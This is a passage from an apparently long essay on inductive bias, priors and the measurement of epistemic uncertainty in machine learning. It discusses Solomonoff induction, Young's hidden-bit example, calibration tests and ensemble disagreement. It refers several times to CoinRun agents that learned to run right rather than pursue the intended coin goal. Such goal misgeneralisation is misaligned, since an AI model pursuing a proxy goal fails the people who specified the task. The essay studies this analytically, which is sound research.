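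The weights depend on the choice of machine, which amounts to a choice of language. In a language with a short word for the end of a level and a long phrase for a coin, "end" might take 10 bits and "coin" 12, and the credences would be the other way round. This is Goodman's problem with "green" and "grue" again. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translator first, so description lengths on the two machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator. But a difference of only 20 bits changes the ratio between two weights by a factor of about a million. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that if we fix the sequence first and choose the machines afterwards, the difference can be any size.

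*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences, because the predictions become independent of it as the data grow. This doesn't help in CoinRun if the hypotheses agree on every level added to the data. Predictions about the next ordinary level will converge, but the ratio of credence in "coin" to credence in "end" will still depend on the choice of machine.

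A bound in Sterkenburg's chapter shows how much the choice of starting weights can matter. A predictor's loss, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what happened. If a mixture of predictors starts by giving one of them a weight w, its total loss will never exceed that predictor's by more than −log₂ w. A mixture that gives the coin rule a weight of 2 to the power −30, and nearly everything else to "end", can therefore lose up to 30 bits more than a predictor that assumes the coin rule. It can lose all 30 on the first moved coin, by giving odds of about a billion to one against what happens. That loss is negligible when averaged over a million levels, but it may be the only loss that matters for a system that meets only one moved coin.

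*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* also suggests placing prior scientific knowledge before the data, so that the sequence is long from the start. If that knowledge included facts about what similar games reward, those facts could favour one of the tied CoinRun hypotheses, and the preference for short programs would matter less.

No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that approximating it doesn't solve the problem, since computable approximations lose the universal convergence that was supposed to make the choice of machine harmless. Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument shows why no computable method can have this convergence. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can build a sequence by repeatedly computing its prediction for the next bit and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of at most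 0.5. A simple program can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's if we choose the machine to suit it, so counting as one is no reason to prefer a method.

The theory also does not show that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. According to Sterkenburg, the convergence result requires only that every hypothesis in the class has some positive weight, and many priors that favour complicated hypotheses over simple ones meet this condition. Any credences can also be translated into description lengths, with a credence of p becoming −log₂ p bits. A learner with credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in effect uses a code in which "coin" takes 0.32 bits and "end" takes 2.32, and swapping the credences swaps the lengths. Every predictor therefore favours hypotheses that are simple in some code,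 so the choice of code needs a justification.

A better argument for simplicity has a narrower conclusion. In *Values in Machine Learning* (2025), Sterkenburg explains that if a learner chooses from a limited enough set of rules, and its examples are independent draws from one source, then with enough examples it will probably choose a rule that does nearly as well on further draws as the best in the set. "Coin" and "end" both make no errors on draws from the original CoinRun levels, so either choice satisfies this guarantee, but the guarantee does not cover levels where the coin has been moved.

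### A network's bias

Most neural networks have no explicit prior, but their inductive bias plays a similar role. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), for example, compares networks' preference for simple functions with Solomonoff induction. Whether we should trust this bias as much as a carefully chosen prior depends on how the network acquired it.

Sterkenburg divides a learning algorithm into a general learning rule and an inductive bias suited to the problem. A rule such as Bayesian updating can have an epistemic justification, one that concerns truth or rational belief rather than convenience or social aims. An inductive bias can have an epistemic motivation, because designers can build in what they believe about the problem. Sterkenburg's example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits from US mail. They knew that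 a visual feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts, so they designed the network to use the same detectors everywhere. Other choices had less to do with digits. The training method needed a smooth measure of error, which ruled out simply counting mistakes, and the team used squared error, although nothing they knew about handwriting required that particular measure.

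The philosophers Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan have argued that data never settle a conclusion by themselves, so non-epistemic values must help fill the gap. Johnson gives the example of a sleeping drug whose trials ignored differences between men's and women's metabolism, so women took doses that were too high. Assuming one metabolism for everyone was simpler, but it also treated men as the standard. Sterkenburg thinks the general argument is too hasty. He argues that if induction has no ultimate justification, values can't provide one either, and that designers can often fill the gap with knowledge of the domain. But he agrees that turning that knowledge into a working algorithm always involves non-epistemic judgements.

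One network can therefore have both well-founded and arbitrary biases. LeCun's design justifies treating a coin in the middle of the screen like a coin at the edge, but it doesn't justify assuming either that a game rewards coins or that it rewards finishing. The CoinRun experiment's designers did not believe that running right was the goal, and nobody decided that the maze agent should prefer a yellow gem to a red line. These biases were habits, so how often the maze agent chose the gem describes its behaviour, not how well the evidence supported colour over shape.

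A network's preference among rules that fit equally well can justify higher credence if similar preferences have usually been right. Suppose engineers trained the same kind of network on 100 games with similar ties between rules, then learned what each game rewarded and found that the network had picked the right rule in 80. They would have a reason to give its choice in the next such game a credence of about 0.8, even if they couldn't explain the bias. The record would count only for similar games, because every learning algorithm does badly on some possible sources of data. Without a record or relevant knowledge of the domain, a network's preference is evidence only of that network's tendencies.

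### One rational division or several

Two careful people with the same evidence might divide their credence differently. Jackson and LaFore, in *Permissivism, Underdetermination, and Evidence*, define permissivism as the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational attitude to a claim. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that any body of evidence allows at most one. Jackson and LaFore mention palaeobiologists who share the same evidence but disagree about whether the plates and spikes of *Stegosaurus* regulated the animal's temperature, protected it or helped it to recognise others of its kind. None of these opinions seems irrational.

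White defends uniqueness by arguing that permissivism makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits a person either to believe a claim or to reject it, then which they do must depend on something unrelated to whether the claim is true, and it is hard to see why they shouldn't switch back and forth at will. Permissivists answer that evidence supports a claim only relative to a prior or a set of standards, such as how much someone cares about finding truths compared with avoiding errors. People with different standards can therefore reach different conclusions without choosing at random. Jackson and LaFore point out that a permissivist need only hold that the evidence alone leaves the matter open, since the evidence and a person's standards together may still settle it.

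Suppose a system has a credence of 0.8 in "coin" but reports only that the game rewards coins. If uniqueness is true, at most one credence is right for its evidence. If that credence is 0.8, the report leaves out a rival that should get 0.2. If it is some other number, the user can't question the 0.8 because the report doesn't give it. If permissivism is true, 0.8 may be rational, but a user with the same evidence and different standards could rationally favour "end". Without knowing the system's prior or standards, the user can't see this and may mistake their effect for a discovery about the game. Permissivism therefore gives the user an extra reason to ask why the system favours "coin".

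It also does not justify every difference of opinion. If two training runs differ only in their random seeds and produce different rules, the difference comes from the seeds. A seed is the kind of arbitrary factor White had in mind, not a standard for weighing evidence. A developer who retrains a model on the same data and finds that the new version favours the other hypothesis has, in effect, switched beliefs without new evidence.

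### When an uneven division is warranted

Evidence from outside the training levels can justify an uneven division on either view. Suppose that in a sample of 100 platform games with a coin at the end of every level, collecting the coin earns the reward in 80 games and reaching the end earns it in the other 20. If there is no reason to think CoinRun is unusual among such games, 0.8 for "coin" and 0.2 for "end" are reasonable priors. Splitting "end" into "far right" and "end wall" would divide the 0.2 between them without changing the 0.8 for "coin".

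Arbitrary divisions often fail this test. If the credence in "coin" falls from 1/2 to 1/3 because someone lengthened the list of hypotheses, or from 0.8 to 0.2 because someone switched to another programming language, it did not measure the evidence. But passing the test does not show that a credence is justified. The CoinRun agents' habit of running right was also stable, and that stability was no reason to believe that the game rewarded running right.

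Often the evidence justifies giving one hypothesis more credence than another but doesn't justify exact numbers. Even a model that has read about many platform games may have no grounds for choosing 0.8 over 0.7 or 0.9. If it reports 0.8, the user can rely on the ranking, but the exact figure is arbitrary.

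## What can a Bayesian learner report when it represents the rivals?

Suppose a learner has every rival in its hypothesis space, holds reasonable credences in them and applies Bayes' theorem without error. Real networks fall well short of this, but the ideal case shows what a learner can report when nothing goes wrong inside it. In machine learning, people usually report a probability for each possible answer, and some also split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Whether an unresolved tie between hypotheses belongs in the epistemic part, as it seems to, depends on which of two common accounts of epistemic uncertainty we use.

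### A hidden bit

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which each input, X, and its label are either 0 or 1. A single fair coin flip permanently sets a hidden bit, J. Each label at X = 0 is a fresh coin flip, independent of J, while every label at X = 1 equals J. The learner knows these rules but not J, and has to predict a label at X = 1 from training data that all come from X = 0.

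The two values of J are rival hypotheses that make the training labels equally probable, so the learner's credence in each stays at one half. It therefore gives a label of 1 a probability of 50 percent at X = 1, the same as at X = 0. In CoinRun, an ordinary level would be X = 0, a level with a moved coin would be X = 1, and J would be the rule for rewards. The rewards on ordinary levels aren't random, but the comparison only requires them to be equally probable under both rules.

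The usual way to distinguish the two 50 percents uses entropy. If an outcome has probability p, the entropy of whether it happens is

h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum, log 2 or about 0.693, when p is one half. Let Y be the label that the learner has to predict and D its training data. Then

H(Y | D) = H(Y | J, D) + I(J; Y | D)

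The total uncertainty, H(Y | D), is the sum of two parts. The aleatoric part, H(Y | J, D), is the average entropy that would remain if the learner knew J. The epistemic part, I(J; Y | D), is the mutual information between J and Y, the average drop in entropy from learning J.

At X = 0, learning J would not help predict the label, so the aleatoric part is log 2 and the epistemic part is 0. At X = 1, anyone who knew J would know the label, so the aleatoric part is 0 and the epistemic part is log 2. An ideal learner can therefore report the difference between a coin flip and an unresolved choice of hypothesis, even though it assigns each label a probability of 50 percent in both cases.

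A million more labels from X = 0 would not change the credences, so the epistemic part would stay at log 2. One label from X = 1 would reveal J and reduce the epistemic part to 0.

### Reducible by what?

Young quotes Kendall and Gal's influential 2017 definition of epistemic uncertainty as what "can be explained away given enough data". *JUCAL* (2026), which introduces a method for adjusting both kinds of uncertainty, similarly expects the epistemic kind to shrink as training data accumulate. Young proves in a few lines that this definition conflicts with the field's usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, the mutual information. By that measure, all the uncertainty at X = 1 is epistemic, but no amount of training data removes it, so none of it fits the definition. If there are only two kinds of uncertainty, it must then be aleatoric, but the aleatoric part is 0.

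Young's solution is to ask which data the learner can get. This gives three kinds of uncertainty:

- Aleatoric uncertainty remains even for someone who knows the true hypothesis. The next label at X = 0 is an example.
- Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away with more data from the same source. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) gives the example of a coin that someone has flipped only a handful of times. A thousand more flips would show whether it is biased.
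- Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty goes away only if the data come from somewhere else. The uncertainty about J is of this kind, and so is the uncertainty about what CoinRun rewards.

Young's distinction is close to Parikh's, which separates ties that fade as the sample grows from structural ties. Young adds a quantity that can be calculated for a particular prediction.

One reply is that practitioners mean "reducible in principle". Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard survey, write that additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty. Their example is a person who doesn't know whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", and who may be as unsure as before a coin flip but could look the word up. On this reading, the uncertainty about J is epistemic and the contradiction disappears.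 Hüllermeier and Waegeman also ask what "reducible" means, and point out that engineers can reduce uncertainty by giving the learner new features of each input as well as more examples. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, also count uncertainty about unfamiliar conditions as epistemic, while noting that more data from the original conditions will not remove it.

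Young accepts that few people would defend the narrower definition if asked, but argues that many still assume it in their work. For example, some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source. Some papers validate a measure of epistemic uncertainty by showing that it falls as the dataset grows, and one widely used method builds this decrease into its formula.

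The complaint about validation seems the strongest, because a method that correctly stayed at log 2 in Young's example would fail such a test, while one that wrongly fell to 0 would pass. The complaint about data collection applies only when the learner has no better source. A system that chose its next example by mutual information would pick X = 1 if it could, since a label there would reveal J and a label at X = 0 would reveal nothing. Young's theorem therefore refutes a slogan more than a considered theory, but the slogan still matters for reporting because a user told that epistemic uncertainty is high may conclude that the system needs more training data of the kind it already has.

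### Noise and rare examples

In a noisy version of the example, the label at X = 1 matches J only with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, the label's entropy given J is h(0.1), or 0.325. The total entropy is still 0.693, so the epistemic part is 0.368. Labels from X = 0 don't change these values either.

Labels from X = 1 still help, although a single label no longer determines J with certainty. If the learner sees a 1 there, its credence that J is 1 rises to 0.9, and its probability of another 1 rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The epistemic part is then h(0.82) − h(0.1), or about 0.146. After two such labels, the epistemic part averages about 0.083. Young proves that after k labels the average is at most (2√(ε(1 − ε)))ᵏ, here 0.6ᵏ, so after ten labels it is below 0.007.

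Real datasets often contain a few examples that distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose one training example in 10,000 comes from X = 1 and there is no noise. The hypotheses then stay tied only until the learner sees such an example. The chance that it has seen none after n examples is 0.9999ⁿ, which is about 90 percent for 1,000 examples and less than 1 percent for 50,000.

With noise, the learner needs several of the rare examples from X = 1 to distinguish the rivals. Let n be the number of training examples and η the share from X = 1. Young shows that at least a quarter of the original epistemic part remains on average as long as nη(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1/2. For ε = 0.1 and η = 1/10,000, this holds up to about 7,800 examples, which would include fewer than one from X = 1 on average. Another of Young's bounds guarantees that the average epistemic part is below 0.01 by about 115,000 examples.

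The distinction between sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible uncertainty is clear in theory but less clear for a developer with a limited budget. If η is above 0, enough data from the same source will distinguish the rivals. But if that takes 100 million examples and the developer can collect only one million, the developer should look for a different source.

These figures also describe a learner that uses every example perfectly. In the maze games of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an ideal learner that considered both goals and read the rewards without error could have told the goals apart from a single level where they earned different rewards. Agents under standard training needed far more such levels. A developer therefore can't assume that a network has resolved an ambiguity just because its training data contained enough information to do so.

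### How more data can increase the doubt

More data from the same source can also raise the epistemic part. Suppose adults need either one or two tablets of a drug, and the learner finds each equally likely. It also finds it equally likely that children need the same dose as adults (J = same) or the other dose (J = different). Before the learner has any data, both values of J make one tablet and two tablets equally probable for a child. Knowing J would therefore not help it predict a child's dose, so the epistemic part, measured as information about J, is 0.

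Trials then show that adults need two tablets. If J is "same", children also need two, and if J is "different", they need one. The trials provide no evidence about J, but the child's dose now depends entirely on it, so the epistemic part has risen from 0 to log 2.

Young gives a general formula for the value of a new observation Z. On average, it reduces the epistemic part by

I(J; Z | D) − I(J; Z | Y, D)

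I(J; Z | D) is how much the learner finds out about J from Z, and I(J; Z | Y, D) is how much someone who already knew the answer Y would find out. When the training source cannot distinguish the hypotheses, its data give the learner no information about J, so the first term is 0 and the reduction is 0 or negative. In the drug example, the learner finds out nothing about J from the adult dose alone, but someone who also knew the child's dose could identify J. The reduction is therefore 0 − log 2.

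The same thing happens with smooth curves. Young considered two hypotheses that agree about a curve between −3 and 3, where all the training points lie, but disagree about how strongly it varies farther out. For a prediction at 4, the epistemic part of the uncertainty rose from 0.0115 with two training points to 0.0145 with 32. The extra points made each hypothesis's own prediction more definite without helping to choose between the hypotheses, so the difference between the predictions mattered more.

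This result is consistent with the rule that new data cannot, on average, increase the total uncertainty about the answer. In the drug example, the total is log 2 both before and after the trials. Before the trials, the formula assigns all of it to the aleatoric part, because someone who knew only J would still be unsure of the child's dose. But much of that uncertainty was about the adult dose, which the trials settled, and few people would call it aleatoric. If we count everything the learner doesn't know about the drug as epistemic, the epistemic part doesn't rise; only the share that depends on J does. A system that reports more doubt about one question after further training may therefore be working correctly.

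Young also uses the result to test for a tie. If the data cannot distinguish the hypotheses, the epistemic part should never fall on average as the sample grows, so a clear fall is evidence that the data can distinguish them. In simulations, the test ruled out a tie in all ten runs where the data did distinguish the hypotheses and in none of the ten where they didn't. But calculating the epistemic part requires knowing the hypotheses and the prior. The absence of a clear fall also doesn't prove a tie, since the epistemic part may be falling too slowly to notice.

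### Why calibration tests miss it

Engineers often check probabilities by testing their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days when it forecast a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for other probabilities. According to Young, the learner in the hidden-bit example "passes every calibration diagnostic", although it is as uncertain about J as it could be.

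Ordinary held-out data would contain only labels from X = 0. The learner assigns a probability of 50 percent to a label of 1, and half the labels are 1, so it passes a calibration test. It would also pass at X = 1 if someone averaged over many separate worlds, each with its own coin flip for J, because the label would be 1 in half of them.

But a tester normally has only one world. If J is 1 and the tester collects 100 labels from X = 1, every one will be 1, and a learner that said 50 percent each time will be badly miscalibrated. Young's claim is therefore true on average over J but false for a test at X = 1 in any single world. Even so, testing calibration isn't a useful way to find the ambiguity, because the first of those labels would already have resolved it. Without such labels, a tester can neither detect nor correct the miscalibration.

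Training a model to predict pairs of answers can expose some ignorance that a calibration test misses. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, note that a calibrated model may give heads a probability of 50 percent because it knows that the coin is fair, or because it cannot tell which of two coins with opposite biases is being flipped. They propose collecting two independent answers for each input and training the model to predict both, letting it see one answer while it predicts the other. If the model already knows the true probabilities, seeing an answer doesn't help, so the size of any change in its prediction measures what it doesn't know.

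*The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with two sets of pictures. Set A contains ambiguous drawings that people see as a vase half the time and as two faces the other half. Set B is an even mixture of clear vases and clear faces, which the classifier has not yet learned to tell apart. A classifier that says "50 percent vase" for every picture is calibrated on both sets. If two people label each picture independently, both will say "vase" for a quarter of the pictures in set A and half of those in set B. Subtracting the square of the average probability, 1/4, gives the variance of the true probability across pictures, which is 0 for set A and 1/4 for set B. A classifier passes the stricter test only if it reports these variances correctly.

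Second answers help only if they are for the right inputs. When X = 0, both labels for an example are coin flips that don't depend on J. The method can show that a model treats different pictures alike within the range of its data, but it can't show what would happen on levels where the coin has been moved unless someone collects answers for those levels.

### What "50 percent" leaves out

A learner that represents J can express the difference before it has seen any labels from X = 1, by predicting two of them together. Both labels equal J, so the probability that both are 1 is 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if they were independent coin flips. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. One agent believes that a coin lands heads two thirds of the time. Another thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the coin always lands heads and a one-third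 chance that it always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next flip, but the first agent gives ten tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 59,000, while the second still gives it 1/3.

This difference can change which decision is best. Wen and colleagues imagine a service that recommends two films to a user, who is equally likely to be one of two types. Users of one type almost certainly like film 1 and never like film 2, and the reverse is true of the other type. Films 3 and 4 are safer individually. Averaged over the two types, the user has a 62 percent chance of liking each of them, compared with 50 percent for film 1 or film 2. A service that uses only these averages recommends films 3 and 4, leaving a chance of more than 10 percent that the user likes neither. If it recommends films 1 and 2 instead, the user will almost certainly like one of them.

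It also matters whether the user can find out more before deciding. Suppose a user wins £10 for guessing the next label correctly and loses £10 for guessing wrongly. The expected gain is zero whether the label is a coin flip or equals J, because the probability is 50 percent either way. Now suppose the user can first pay £2 to see another label from the same input. This wastes £2 if the labels are coin flips, but if they equal J, the user is then certain to guess correctly and comes out £8 ahead.

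Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention a Bayesian argument that the source of uncertainty doesn't matter to an agent that must decide at once. That is right when the agent must make a single guess and can't learn more, but many users can wait, ask someone or run a test. A report of "50 percent" omits the fact most useful to them, which is whether any of these would help.

Reporting the epistemic part as a second number is an improvement, but an incomplete one. Young points out that a single epistemic number does not separate cases that call for more data from cases that call for different data. The number also depends on the prior. A learner with credences of 0.8 in "coin" and 0.2 in "end" has an epistemic part of 0.50 on a level where the rules imply different outcomes. With credences of 0.99 and 0.01, it is 0.056. The training levels fit both rules equally well in either case, so a low number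 does not mean that the data have settled the question.

Researchers disagree about whether a tie like Young's counts as high epistemic uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, from ICLR Blogposts, describes a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one giving an event probability 1 and the other giving it probability 0. If the learner gives the two models equal credence, its epistemic uncertainty, measured by mutual information, is as high as it can be. Other researchers hold that epistemic uncertainty should shrink with the set of plausible models, so they would put it close to zero because only two are left. A user who was told that epistemic uncertainty was close to zero, without an explanation, could make a serious mistake.

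When two hypotheses are tied, the learner can avoid these problems by stating both hypotheses, its credence in each and an observation that would distinguish them. An ordinary network may not have this information, because it can learn to output 50 percent at X = 1 without representing the two values of J separately. Young argues that comparing several such networks does not reliably recover the two values.

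### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) proposes abandoning the two-way scheme. It argues that researchers use "epistemic uncertainty" for several quantities that can differ, including uncertainty about a model's parameters and how much its predictive uncertainty would eventually fall with more data. The paper proposes starting from a decision and a loss, which measures how bad each action would be in each possible situation. Uncertainty is then the loss the learner expects from the action it considers best. If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is −log p, as in Williamson's argument, the uncertainty is the entropy.

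The reducible part is the current uncertainty minus the uncertainty expected after unlimited further data, gathered according to a stated policy. In Young's example, the current uncertainty is log 2, which is entirely irreducible if the policy is to sample only from X = 0 and entirely reducible if the policy includes X = 1. These results are consistent because reducibility is defined relative to the policy.

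On this view, mutual information is only an estimate of how far the uncertainty will fall. Bickford Smith and colleagues justify it as an estimate of the long-run fall when the data eventually lead the learner to a single setting of its parameters. They show that even then it can be far off if the learner has seen little data. Data from X = 0 never lead the learner to a single value of J, so the estimated fall of log 2 never occurs.

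Starting from the decision also shows when a tie doesn't matter. Suppose an agent with credences of 0.8 in "coin" and 0.2 in "end" earns 1 point for reaching the right target and has time to reach only one. Its best choice is the coin, with an expected loss of 0.2 points that one test level could remove. If it has time to collect the coin and then run to the end, it can earn the point either way, so the uncertainty that matters for this decision is zero even though its credences haven't changed.

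The proposal requires someone to specify the loss, which a general-purpose system usually doesn't know. A chatbot, for example, may give the same answer to people who face very different decisions. Since nobody has unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of a limited amount, which usually means simulating that data with the model. The simulation can't account for a hypothesis that the model lacks.

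Chatbots can also get data by asking the user a question, which the standard scheme neglects. The ICLR post notes that uncertainty about an unclear request looks irreducible if the chatbot has to answer immediately and reducible if it can ask what the user meant. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, conclude that splitting uncertainty into two numbers is too limited for language-model agents that interact with users. Young's three kinds are easier to apply than a full analysis of the decision, because they require only a list of the ways more data could arrive. The full analysis is better when the user's options are known, because it can show whether the best action is the same under every hypothesis.

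### Ambiguity that never reaches the predictions

A learner can also be uncertain about its parameters when its predictions are settled. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, studies networks in which this happens. Suppose one hidden neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the network adds the results to get the absolute value of x. Swapping the two neurons changes the positions of the weights but not the output for any x. A network with five different hidden neurons has 5! = 120 arrangements that all give the same output.

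With unlimited data, an ideal Bayesian learner would know the function but still divide its credence equally among the 120 arrangements. It would remain uncertain about individual weights, but its predictions would have zero variance because every arrangement produces the same outputs. If a network has more neurons than the function requires, even more sets of weights fit equally well, since one neuron's contribution can be split among several in any proportions.

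Rügamer confirmed this in small networks trained on 64 to 16,384 examples. As the number of examples grew, the predictions converged on the true function while the overall variance of the weights stayed about the same. When Rügamer looked at only one arrangement of the neurons, the variance of the weights vanished too.

A user doesn't need to know about this ambiguity, for the same reason that a player doesn't need to know whether a learner has recorded the coin as worth 1 point or 10. But engineers sometimes need to know about it. For example, some methods for teaching a network a new task protect the weights that seemed important for the old one. Rügamer found that the ambiguity distorts these estimates of importance, so the network changes too little and adapts less well.

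The result applies only when the data have fixed the function for all the relevant inputs, which the original CoinRun levels do not do. Otherwise, differences in weights can still matter. To decide whether to tell a user about an ambiguity, a developer has to compare the predictions on inputs the system may receive, including kinds of input missing from training.

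## Does disagreement among separately trained models reveal the ambiguity?

An ordinary network does not store probabilities for rival hypotheses, so engineers often train an ensemble of separate networks and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. But even when the data fit two rules, the networks may all learn the same one, as the CoinRun agents did when they learned to run right. Whether an ensemble reveals the ambiguity depends on what makes its members differ.

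### How an ensemble produces a score

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) describe the usual method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. An engineer trains several networks of the same design, five by default, on the whole dataset. Each network starts from different random weights and sees the examples in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the members' probabilities. The researchers also tried giving each member its own random resample of the data, which contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples, but this made the results worse.

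Engineers usually measure disagreement in an ensemble by taking the entropy of the average prediction and subtracting the average entropy of the members' own predictions. This score has the same form as the epistemic part of an ideal learner's uncertainty, with ensemble members in place of hypotheses. If every member gives an event a probability of 50 percent, the entropy of the average and each member's entropy are both 0.693, so the score is 0. If half the members give the event 90 percent and the other half give it 10 percent, the average is still 50 percent, but each member's entropy is only 0.325, so the score is 0.368. *JUCAL* describes the standard interpretation, in which agreement on an uncertain prediction indicates aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement between confident predictions indicates epistemic uncertainty.

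That reading treats the members as random draws from the posterior, so that a hypothesis with a credence of 0.2 would turn up in about a fifth of them. The recipe doesn't ensure this. The score is also zero whenever all the members give the same probabilities, however many members there are. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) proves the same for a modified version of the score.

### Networks with the same preference

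Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed early on how separately trained models can agree even when the data don't settle which hypothesis is right. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes using that feature alone. A "linear" feature needs one piece, while a "5-slab" feature, where the classes alternate in five bands, needs four.

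The researchers trained networks on data with one linear feature and 49 slab features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the linear feature. Scrambling all the slab features did not affect their performance, while scrambling the linear one reduced it to chance.

A version with pictures is closer to the CoinRun tie. One class showed a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and the other a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck, so the digit and the vehicle predicted the class almost equally well. Networks of four different designs all relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one design distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. The members of an ensemble of such networks would presumably all give the same confident answer for a 1 above a car.

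Shah and colleagues then tested ensembles on two datasets. In the first, all the features were 5-slabs and therefore equally simple, and networks with different random starts relied on different features. A single network classified about 75 percent of the test examples correctly, and combining five or ten networks improved on this by about 15 or 20 percent. The second dataset had many 7-slab features without noise and one noisy linear feature, which could give the right answer at most 75 percent of the time. Every network relied on the noisy feature, learned nearly the same boundary and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75 percent.

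In the noisy case, a rule based on a slab feature would have fitted the data better, so the hypotheses were not tied. The networks' shared bias toward simplicity outweighed that evidence. These experiments measured accuracy rather than disagreement, but disagreement can't reveal mistakes the networks share.

The datasets were artificial and most of the networks small, so the results don't show how often this happens elsewhere. But they do show why a new random seed may not help. The seed changes a network's starting weights but not the training method's bias toward simple features. Making the starting weights ten times larger or smaller didn't change that bias either. It weakened only when training started from a network that had already learned to use slab features.

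### Agreement that comes from successful training

Members can also agree because each of them has learned the best possible prediction. Young proved this for predictors trained across many tasks, using the noisy version of the hidden-bit example. Labels at X = 1 match J 90 percent of the time, and labels at X = 0 reveal nothing about it. J is set afresh for each task. The network receives examples from X = 0, predicts a label at X = 1 and is then trained on the actual label. Over many tasks that label is 1 half the time, so the best prediction is 50 percent. As training approaches this optimum, the members' predictions converge on 50 percent and their disagreement falls to zero, however large the ensemble.

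Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. Their average disagreement fell from 0.231 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms) early in training to 0.00035 nats at the end. The true epistemic part of the uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout. The early figure was closer only by accident, because it came from the networks' random starting weights.

Each trained member predicts 50 percent, which is correct for a learner that doesn't know J, so none is overconfident. But because they all agree, their predictions don't show that the uncertainty comes from not knowing J. In an ensemble drawn from the posterior, half the members would predict 90 percent and half would predict 10 percent. The average would also be 50 percent, but the disagreement would be 0.368. Someone who saw eight members all predicting 50 percent would naturally conclude that the label was a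 coin flip. Asking a model to predict two labels together could still distinguish ignorance of J from a coin flip, if its training had included such predictions.

The proof assumes that training reaches the best predictor and that there is only one. Young applies it to models that learn a new task from examples in their input, as language models can. The proof doesn't cover a network trained once on a single dataset that many rules fit.

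### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

For that situation, Young analysed linear models with more weights than training examples. Suppose a model has two features and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training example. Then w₂ never affects the training error, so each member keeps the value of w₂ it had before training.

If the starting weights have a standard deviation of α, the members' predictions for an input with x₂ = 1 will differ with a variance of α². An engineer who sets α to 0.1 gets a variance of 0.01, and one who sets it to 10 gets a variance of 100, with the same data in both cases. In general, the variance of the predictions at an input x is

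α² ‖Px‖²

where Px is the part of x at right angles to all the training inputs.

Suppose the true weights came from a distribution with standard deviation τ. The correct variance would then be τ² ‖Px‖², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)² unless α happens to equal τ. In simulations with 60 weights, 20 training examples and 256 members, the ensemble's measured variance matched α² ‖Px‖² with a median error of 1.9 percent across a wide range of α.

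Young concludes that disagreement tracks the training procedure rather than epistemic uncertainty. This seems too strong for the linear case, because the factor ‖Px‖² appears in both formulas. It is zero for inputs whose answers the data determine, and it grows with how much of the input the data never covered. An ensemble can therefore rank inputs correctly by uncertainty even though the size of its score is arbitrary.

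The size of the score matters to anyone who uses it to decide when to stop trusting a model. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examined an ensemble of robot motion predictors that shared part of their network. Training the members independently improved the uncertainty estimates by a factor of about two, but the independently trained ensemble was still 5.2 times overconfident when predicting 100 steps ahead. Ranges that should have contained the true value 68 percent of the time did so only 15 percent of the time.

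### Elements that nobody has measured together

Sevi and Laulainen (2026), in *Stable but Hidden*, studied a tie that arises naturally in the search for new materials. Researchers may have measured many mixtures that contain element A and many that contain element B, but none that contain both. Let x_A and x_B be the shares of the two elements in a mixture, and suppose the true property is

g(x) + λ x_A x_B

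The product x_A x_B is zero whenever either element is missing, so every value of λ fits the existing measurements equally well. If a new mixture is 30 percent A and 20 percent B, the product is 0.06, so the interaction adds 0.6 to the property if λ = 10 and subtracts 0.6 if λ = −10.

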